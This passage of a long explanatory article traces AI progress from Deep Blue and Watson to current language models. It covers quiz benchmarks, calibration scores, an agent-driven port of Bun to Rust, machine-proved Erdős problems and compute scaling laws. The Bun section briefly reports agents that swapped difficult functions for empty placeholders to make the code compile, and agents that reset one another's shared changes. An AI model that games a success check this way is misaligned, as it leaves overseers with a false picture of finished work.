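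Watson improved further before the televised match. Its best answer was right on 75.4% of the match's clues, and on 94.1% of those it was confident enough to attempt, according to figures from the researcher Daniel O'Leary cited in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026). The match's two games had only about 120 clues, so the margin of error on the 75.4% is about 8 points either way.

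IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures, sound or video, so Watson didn't have to see or hear as human contestants do. They also left out categories that the host had to explain. In one such category, contestants were given the word "Vain" and had to name the two American states whose postal codes form it (Virginia and Indiana). Ordinary puns and rhymes stayed in.

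Watson wrongly answered "Toronto" to the Final Jeopardy clue in the category "US Cities", but its confidence was appropriately low. It gave Toronto 14%, Chicago 11% and Omaha 10%, so it would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but every player must answer Final Jeopardy. Gianchandani reports that the team had deliberately avoided treating categories as strict rules. They had once forced Watson to choose one of the twelve calendar months whenever a clue asked for a month, and it then missed "Ramadan" on a clue about the Muslim calendar.

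### How much did the buzzer matter?

Players may buzz only after the host has finished reading and a light has come on, and anyone who buzzes early is locked out for a fraction of a second. In a Slate essay excerpted in Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011), Jennings complained that fast buzzing wins more games between people than fast thinking, and that a machine with perfect timing has an even bigger advantage. The surgeon Scott Wolfe estimated in The New Yorker (2011) that a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press a button. Watson also received each clue as text when the other players saw it on the screen, as dreeves noted in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (2011), so it did not have to read or listen.

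Watson's supporters replied that it had to press a physical button, as the people did, and had to wait for the signal before it started. People can beat their reaction time by listening to the host and anticipating when the signal will come, and Jennings has said that he played this way. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson won about 70% of contested buzzes against two players of the highest class, compared with the third it would have won if all three players were equally fast.

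Figures from IBM's two papers allow a rough check on how much Watson's buzzer speed mattered. The calculation assumes that Watson attempts 70% of clues, as in 2010, that each opponent attempts 85.5%, and that the players decide independently. If Watson wins 70% of the contested buzzes, it answers first on about 49% of clues and each opponent on about 25%. If all three are equally fast, Watson's share falls to 27% and each opponent's rises to 36%. Against average contestants, Watson would still lead at equal speed, with 36% to each opponent's 30%. Watson had improved by February 2011, so the gap in knowledge was smaller than in this calculation, but the buzzer probably made a large difference to the result against Jennings and Rutter.

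Two televised games are also too few to measure Watson's strength, as Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match. The practice games are better evidence. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson played 73 games against people who had appeared on the show no more than three times, and won 47 (64%). In autumn 2010, an improved version played 55 games against finalists and semi-finalists from the show's annual Tournament of Champions, and won 39 (71%). Three equally strong players would each win about a third of their games. The clues came from episodes that the producers had recorded but not yet broadcast, so neither Watson nor its opponents could have seen them.

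Betting also helped Watson win. A player who finds one of the hidden "Daily Double" clues answers it alone and chooses how much to stake on it. Tesauro and colleagues built a simulator that ignored the clues' content and modelled only how often players buzzed and were right. Watson learned how much to bet from millions of simulated games, and during play it calculated where the Daily Doubles were most likely to be. In simulation, these strategies raised its chance of winning from 50% to 70% with no change in how well it answered clues.

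### Watson outside the quiz

IBM wanted to use Watson's software for other kinds of questions, so the team also tested it on factual questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which were worded more plainly than *Jeopardy!* clues. In mid-2008, the unmodified software answered about 35% correctly. Engineers from IBM and Carnegie Mellon University then spent a few weeks adding parts of two older TREC systems and retraining the final ranking on TREC questions, which raised accuracy to over 60%. The older systems each scored below 50% on the same questions. The team repeated the experiment in 2010 with an improved version of Watson's software, which scored 51% before adaptation and 67% afterwards.

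This was a success, though IBM ran the experiment itself and TREC is fairly similar to *Jeopardy!*, since both ask for short factual answers. Each new set of questions also required several weeks of engineering, which limited how general the system was.

In his 2011 talk, Ferrucci named health care among the main uses he foresaw for Watson, and IBM went on to invest heavily in it, with disappointing results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began work with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise doctors on treating leukaemia. The hospital never adopted the system for routine care, and in late 2016 University of Texas System auditors reported that the project had cost more than $62 million. They examined contracts and payments and gave no opinion on how well the software worked.

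IBM trained another product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of the product's treatment recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". According to the documents, the errors came from training it on a small number of invented patient cases. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

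Watson may have done better at Jeopardy! than in medicine partly because it learned to estimate its confidence from thousands of past clues, each with one agreed answer. Hospitals had nothing comparable for choosing a cancer treatment, where specialists often disagree and the outcome may not be known for years. Poor management and rushed marketing may also have contributed to the failure in medicine, so it is not a reliable measure of what the technology could do.

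### Language models on Jeopardy! clues

The first comparisons used the clues from Watson's own match. *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (O'Leary, 2023) found that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been confident. Those clues and their answers had been public for twelve years, so they could have been in both chatbots' training data.

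*Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs* (2024), an informal test on a programmer's blog, used a larger sample of 2,000 clues from a public collection. The programmer removed clues that linked to pictures or sound and gave each model one worked example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered 96.2% correctly, its older GPT-3.5 Turbo 89.6%, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters 62.9%. GPT-4 Turbo also graded all the answers, including its own. The programmer estimated, without measuring, that about 1% of the grades were wrong, which would not change the overall picture. A greater weakness is that all the clues were old and available online, so the scores may partly reflect memorization.

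Noever and McKee used each clue's date to try to separate a model's knowledge from its memory of old clues. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. It had to answer every clue and got 67.0% right. On 8,950 clues broadcast from 2025 onwards, after its training data ended, it got 65.0% right. The drop should have been much larger if the model had mostly been repeating memorized answers. A program graded the answers by comparing their wording with the official response. This probably lowered the model's score by a few points, because the program rejects some correct answers that are phrased differently.

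They also gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that Anthropic released in 2026, two random samples of 300 clues. It got 96% of the older clues right and 95% of those from 2025 onwards, each with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The paper describes the newer sample as coming from after the model's training, but gives no cutoff date for Opus 4.8, and a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on text from 2025. Qwen's result is therefore better evidence against memorisation, even though its score is lower. Even new clues often test the same facts as older ones, although the show seldom repeats a clue word for word.

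The paper is less fair to Watson when it claims that the system would have scored zero by design on clues written after it was built, because its store of text was fixed. Watson's 86 wins in practice games on unbroadcast clues contradict this. A fixed store of text does prevent a system from knowing about later events, but a language model without internet access has the same limitation.

Even with these reservations, the gain in accuracy is large. Watson's best answer was wrong on about 25% of the clues in its match, while Opus 4.8 was wrong on about 5% of the clues in its samples. Watson, which IBM built for this one game, ran on 90 servers that took up a room. The small Qwen model fits in a 9-gigabyte file and runs on a single graphics processor. It falls several points short of Watson's accuracy, but Noever and McKee found that Qwen2.5-32B, a version about twice the size, came within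 two points of Watson on a smaller sample of 1,384 clues with more lenient grading.

Qwen's mistakes follow a different pattern from people's. Clues with higher dollar values are harder for human contestants, but Qwen's score fell only from 71% on easy clues to 64% on hard ones. It did best on science (88%) and places (87%) and worst on wordplay (58%), where the answer may depend on an anagram or a rhyme. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes spelling harder for them to work with. On Final Jeopardy clues, which tend to need several steps of reasoning, Qwen scored 48%. Tesauro and colleagues put average contestants at about 50% on these clues and the ten best players at 66%.

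### Knowing when not to answer

All these tests forced the models to answer. A contestant also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Early language models were poor at this. *GRACE* (2025) compared models with teams of people on quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time, so a player can risk buzzing early or wait for more information. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. As more clues appeared, people who knew the answer became more willing to buzz, while the models became less willing. GPT-4 was the most likely to buzz with a wrong answer.

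Later models have taken a harder test of the same ability. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score resembles a game of *Jeopardy!* in which every clue has the same value:

score = percentage right − percentage wrong

A model loses no points for declining to answer, but it can score below zero if it guesses badly. At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

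The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported a rate of 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. This was the lowest at the time and less than a third of GPT-5's rate, which must therefore have been above 84%. GPT-5 was also one of the most accurate models on the test, so knowing more did not make it reliably decline to answer when it didn't know.

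The scores have risen quickly since then. On a version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with models from spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 33. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, 57%, but scored only 20 because it got about 37% wrong. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

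These results can be converted into Watson's two measures. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and has a score of 46, so it must get 22% wrong and leave 10% unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must get about 59% right and 5% wrong. The calculation counts partial answers as unanswered.

| Model | Percent answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older question set) | 94% | 61% |
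| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher because it makes far fewer mistakes. Carbon's figures are almost the same as Ken Jennings's in 2004, but they aren't comparable, because these are specialist questions and Jennings had to beat two opponents to the buzzer. The range between the models suggests that abstaining is a separate skill from knowledge and depends on how a company trains its model. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, with a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its overall score is not among the top three. A model can reach a low rate by declining to answer most questions it is uncertain about, but it then also skips some it would have got right.

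This weakness would hurt a frontier model much less on *Jeopardy!* clues. If Opus 4.8 answered every clue and got 95% right, it would score 90 on the same scale, and perfect judgement about when not to answer could add only 5 points. Watson gained more from its judgement. Ferrucci and colleagues suggest that in 2010 it would have got a little under 70% of clues right if forced to answer them all, for a score of less than 40. It scored about 49 by attempting 70% of clues and getting 85% of those right.

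### Speed, and a match with a current model

Watson also needed to have its answer ready within a few seconds. Qwen2.5-14B took a median of 0.83 seconds per clue, so a small model is fast enough. Noever and McKee published no response time for Opus 4.8. The top AA-Omniscience scores come from models at their high or maximum reasoning settings, where they may write at length before answering. A model playing Jeopardy! would need a setting that is both fast and accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's 96.2% suggests this is possible, since it was not a reasoning model and answered directly, but it was not under time pressure in that test.

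Suppose a current model answers in time, attempts every clue and is right on 95% of them. If it played two of the ten best human players and all three were equally fast on the buzzer, it would get the first chance to answer on about 39% of clues and each opponent on about 31%, by the same rough calculation as for Watson. The model would be only a slight favourite, because players of that class already attempt most clues and get over 90% of them right. If it won 70% of contested buzzes, as Watson did, it would get the first chance on about 71% of clues.

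## What can one system do now that neither machine could?

A current language model can play chess, answer quiz clues, write software and prove theorems. It can also attempt tasks that nobody trained it for if someone describes them. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Watson's engineers needed several weeks to prepare it for a new set of factual questions.

### Learning a task from an instruction

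Murray Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that if the rules of chess changed even a little, his team would have to build a new system. A user can explain the changed rule to a language model in one sentence, and the model can play the new game without an engineer altering it first, though it may play badly.

Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a shop wants to sort messages from its customers and gives a model this text:

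```
The parcel came a week late.   → delivery
You charged me twice.          → payment
The box was crushed.           → delivery
My card was refused.           →
```

A good model will continue with "payment", because the right category is also the best prediction of the next word. The examples are only part of the text the model is continuing. They don't change its parameters, so nothing from them carries over to the next user's conversation. Before such models existed, the shop would have had to collect many sorted messages and train a separate program on them.

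The term comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. They tested the same model with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input. On a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64% right with no examples and 71% with 64 of them. It could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, so a few examples could not teach it a skill it had not learned in training. Later models can often do a new task from an instruction alone.

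In 2022, two years after GPT-3 and 25 years after the match, Campbell was still cautious. IoT World Today's *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI* quotes him as saying that AI systems mostly "tend to be as narrow now as they were in 1997". He made an exception for systems based on large language models, which he thought had begun to do more than one thing in the previous two or three years. His description was fair, since most AI in use then consisted of separate programs for jobs such as recognising faces or recommending films.

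Campbell's exception now describes every leading model. GPT-6 Astra has a chess rating of about 2000 on the Lichess scale and has solved mathematical problems that were open until this year. Campbell also said in 2022 that software engineering was in an early phase, in which AI could help by suggesting small pieces of code. By 2026, AI agents were rewriting whole programs.

### Half a million lines of code

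Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release most of a program's memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. The language Rust catches a large share of these mistakes before a program can run, but switching to it meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that this would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. AI agents supervised by one engineer did it in 11 days in May 2026.

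Sumner mostly used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to look for ways the code was wrong.

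None of the code in the agents' first draft worked. They fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented it from compiling, then ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the failures until every test passed on all six types of computer Bun supports.

Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, some agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that shelved or reset changes in the shared files. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

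The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check also did necessary work, which stopped happening because Rust removes checks of that type from the finished program. He also counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed.

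Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. It is easier to check than most such accounts because Bun's code and tests are public and other companies use the program. Sumner quotes an engineer at the software company Prisma who said the new version handled failures the old one had not.

The port also had two advantages that most software projects start without. The old program showed what the new one should do in every situation, and the tests, with about a million individual checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The port is therefore weak evidence that agents could design a program of this size from scratch.

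### Open problems in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and about 650 of them were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on this set. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its answer as a formal proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer could check it.

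GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One of those four was Claude Fable 5, an early version of which had translated Bun. So no single system produced all of the most impressive results of 2026, though each of these models can attempt both kinds of work.

Epoch AI also ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more problems:

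| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which less than $6,000 went to successful ones. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, but it made 172 attempts at other problems without solving any.

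The test is harder than finding a proof, because the proof must also be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in the year, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep earlier result from scratch. In some of its failures, Astra may therefore have found an argument but not translated it into Lean in time.

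By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had published on 6 October. The manuscripts, mostly written by a model the company has not released, covered 372 problems or groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported.

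Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the collection's result on the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026). That depends on the proof being right, and mathematicians have not finished checking the collection:

- About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even if each of the 372 groups has only one main result, that is more than 150.
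- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one of them, on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) has the details).
- The company revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements or citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported.
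- The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Outsiders can't currently calculate a success rate because the company chose which results to publish.

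Checking the rest will be slow because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems but could not understand it. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown the paper away.

Lean doesn't remove the need for human readers either. The computer confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people must check that this statement is the theorem they care about. A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument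 in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably still a valid solution.

In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it, so nobody else can check the claim yet.

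Bloom's 68 problems are better evidence than the size of the collection. He chose them for their difficulty before OpenAI published anything, so the company could not have selected them to suit its model. Epoch AI solved five of the 17 in its own runs, so others solved at least 12 in about two months.

### Where current systems fail

The agents that translated Bun and the models that wrote proofs in Lean could run an automatic check, see what was wrong and try again. Much other work has no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 by giving them the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

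Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the result fits the pattern of the successes. A program can detect that an agent's code has crashed, but only an experienced researcher is likely to notice that an experiment doesn't answer the question.

Agents also have trouble with long tasks in ordinary computer programs. In the June 2026 paper that introduced OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of them. An agent could do most steps well and still score this low. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. But an office that has to find and fix the one wrong step may save little time. GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since June may do better.

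Physical work is harder still. The web provided an enormous amount of text for training language models, but there is no comparable data on the movements and forces involved in folding a shirt or loading a dishwasher. Companies have to collect much of it by having people guide robots through the tasks.

Some robots can now work in places they have not seen before. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots controlled by its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though not reliably. That year's BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robot-control programs on 50 simulated household tasks. The winner scored about 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot NEO in October 2025 and planned to have employees control the robot remotely for chores that NEO could not yet do.

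These results are about a year old, so the best robots have probably improved since. The robots tested were still far from matching most adults, who can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but like Deep Blue, they can do only one job.

### Revenue, adoption and productivity

Another measure of progress is its effect on the economy. Deep Blue itself had almost none, since IBM retired it within months of the match. The companies that make today's leading models have large revenues. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

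These numbers are unaudited, and annualised revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that is much higher than what customers paid over the past year. Growth on this scale still shows that many customers find the models worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the models have become, because sales also depend on prices, marketing and how many people have heard of the product.

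Adoption has grown more slowly. In surveys by the US Census Bureau, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. In both surveys, a firm that uses AI a little counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

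The gap between what AI can do and the effect it has is clearest in software. According to an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much code. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work needed to release a program, and that planning, testing, review and everything else take the other 64%. If AI makes only the coding 2.8 times as fast, the work per release falls to

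0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and the same team can make 1/0.77, or 1.3, times as many releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and other explanations are possible, such as agents writing longer code than people would for the same purpose. But the calculation applies to any job in which AI speeds up some of the steps and people still have to do the rest.

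The downloads suggest that demand is another limit. Users have only so much time and need for new programs, so producing more of them does not create proportionally more value.

Businesses also take time to reorganise. American factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. AI may follow a similar course. If it does, its economic effect would keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving.

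A system's revenue can be a poor measure of its ability. Stockfish is free, so sales figures barely reflect its strength at chess. Watson for Oncology found buyers even though its advice was reportedly flawed.

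## How much of the progress comes from scale?

The largest known training run used about a billion times as much computation as AlexNet did in 2012, and training methods have also improved. In recent years, more computation and better methods seem to have contributed about equally to benchmark results. That split is very uncertain, partly because some of the best methods help only at large scale.

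### Machine speed

On a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations, Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at 11.38 billion FLOP per second. Watson ran at about 80 trillion, roughly 7,000 times as fast. The largest AI data centre known today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the site could in theory do about 1.5 × 10²¹. That is 130 billion times Deep Blue's speed and almost 20 million times Watson's.

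The comparison somewhat overstates Colossus 2's advantage. The two IBM figures are measured speeds with 64-bit numbers, while the Colossus 2 figure is a theoretical maximum with the shorter 16-bit numbers that suit neural networks. An H100 is about 15 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

Even an exact ratio of computing speeds would not measure capability. Deep Blue's figure leaves out its 480 chess chips, which did most of the searching but no floating-point arithmetic. A modern phone can do more FLOP per second than Deep Blue's processors, but it needs a program to play chess at all. Installing Stockfish would let it beat Deep Blue easily without changing its speed. A data centre also divides its speed among many users and jobs.

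Training compute is a better measure for systems that learn, because it counts the operations that shaped the system. It barely applies to the two IBM machines, since people set nearly all of Deep Blue's values and Watson mainly learned how to weight the scores from hand-written programs.

### Training compute since 2012

Language models process text in tokens, pieces that are often a word or part of one. Besides the two FLOP per parameter needed to read a token, training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

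training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure researchers usually cite.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
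| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 670,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 billion |

The first four figures come from a paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, via Visual Capitalist, and the last two are estimates by Epoch AI, where Sevilla works. TD-Gammon was a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote it, later worked on Watson's betting.

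Developers of the newest models rarely publish the two numbers used in the formula. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI then estimates the computation from the hardware and training time, the cost, or benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI expects its most speculative estimates to be right only within a factor of 30 in either direction. An error of that size hardly matters in a comparison with AlexNet, but it could reverse the order of two current models.

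The training compute of notable systems doubled about every 21 months until about 2010, according to Our World in Data, as quoted by Human Progress, and has doubled roughly every six months since. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still that of xAI's Grok 4. It was already the largest in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If the trend has continued, the largest run today is about ten times bigger than Grok 4's, but no company has published enough for anyone to check.

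The growth has not been steady at every company. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run therefore captures less of the effort behind a model than it did for GPT-3.

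Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training growing 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together these give 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Because the two rates multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter. This split is approximate because the two rates cover different periods.

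Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that money pays for serving customers as well as for training.

Training compute has grown faster than the performance of the computers used, partly because training runs have become longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, because their owners used more and better chips. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3, which took two weeks to train in 2020, would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest electricity supply could draw 13 megawatts. Epoch AI gives a figure of 280 megawatts for Colossus, and the largest sites are now approaching 1,000 megawatts, about what a million American homes use.

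### Scaling laws

Companies were willing to spend this much partly because they could predict some of what the money would buy. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan's team concluded that a developer with a bigger budget should spend most of it on a larger model and only a little on more text.

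In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with Kaplan's team. After training more than 400 models, they recommended increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. They attributed the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had adjusted the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and traced the disagreement mainly to other details, including the computation in a network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out of its count.

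Hoffmann's team summarised its results in a formula for the loss L, a measure of prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data.

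The original paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from the paper's charts and found that these constants fitted it badly. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

DeepMind tested its conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Both sets of constants predict a lower loss for Chinchilla:

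| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss, original constants | 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 = 1.993 | 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937 |
| Loss, corrected constants | 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000 | 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 |

Gopher's penalty for limited data was much larger than its penalty for limited size, so DeepMind had used too much of the computation on parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. The correction reduces the predicted gap between them from 0.057 to 0.026, and it matters even more for planning a new model. At Chinchilla's budget, the original constants give an optimum of about 90 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's own advice, while the corrected constants give about 18.

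With the corrected constants, the formula implies that halving both penalties takes about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the computation. Halving them again multiplies the computation by another 49.

### From prediction error to abilities

A reduction of 0.026 in loss raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 13.5% to 13.9%. Yet Chinchilla got 67.6% of the questions right on MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from the difference in loss.

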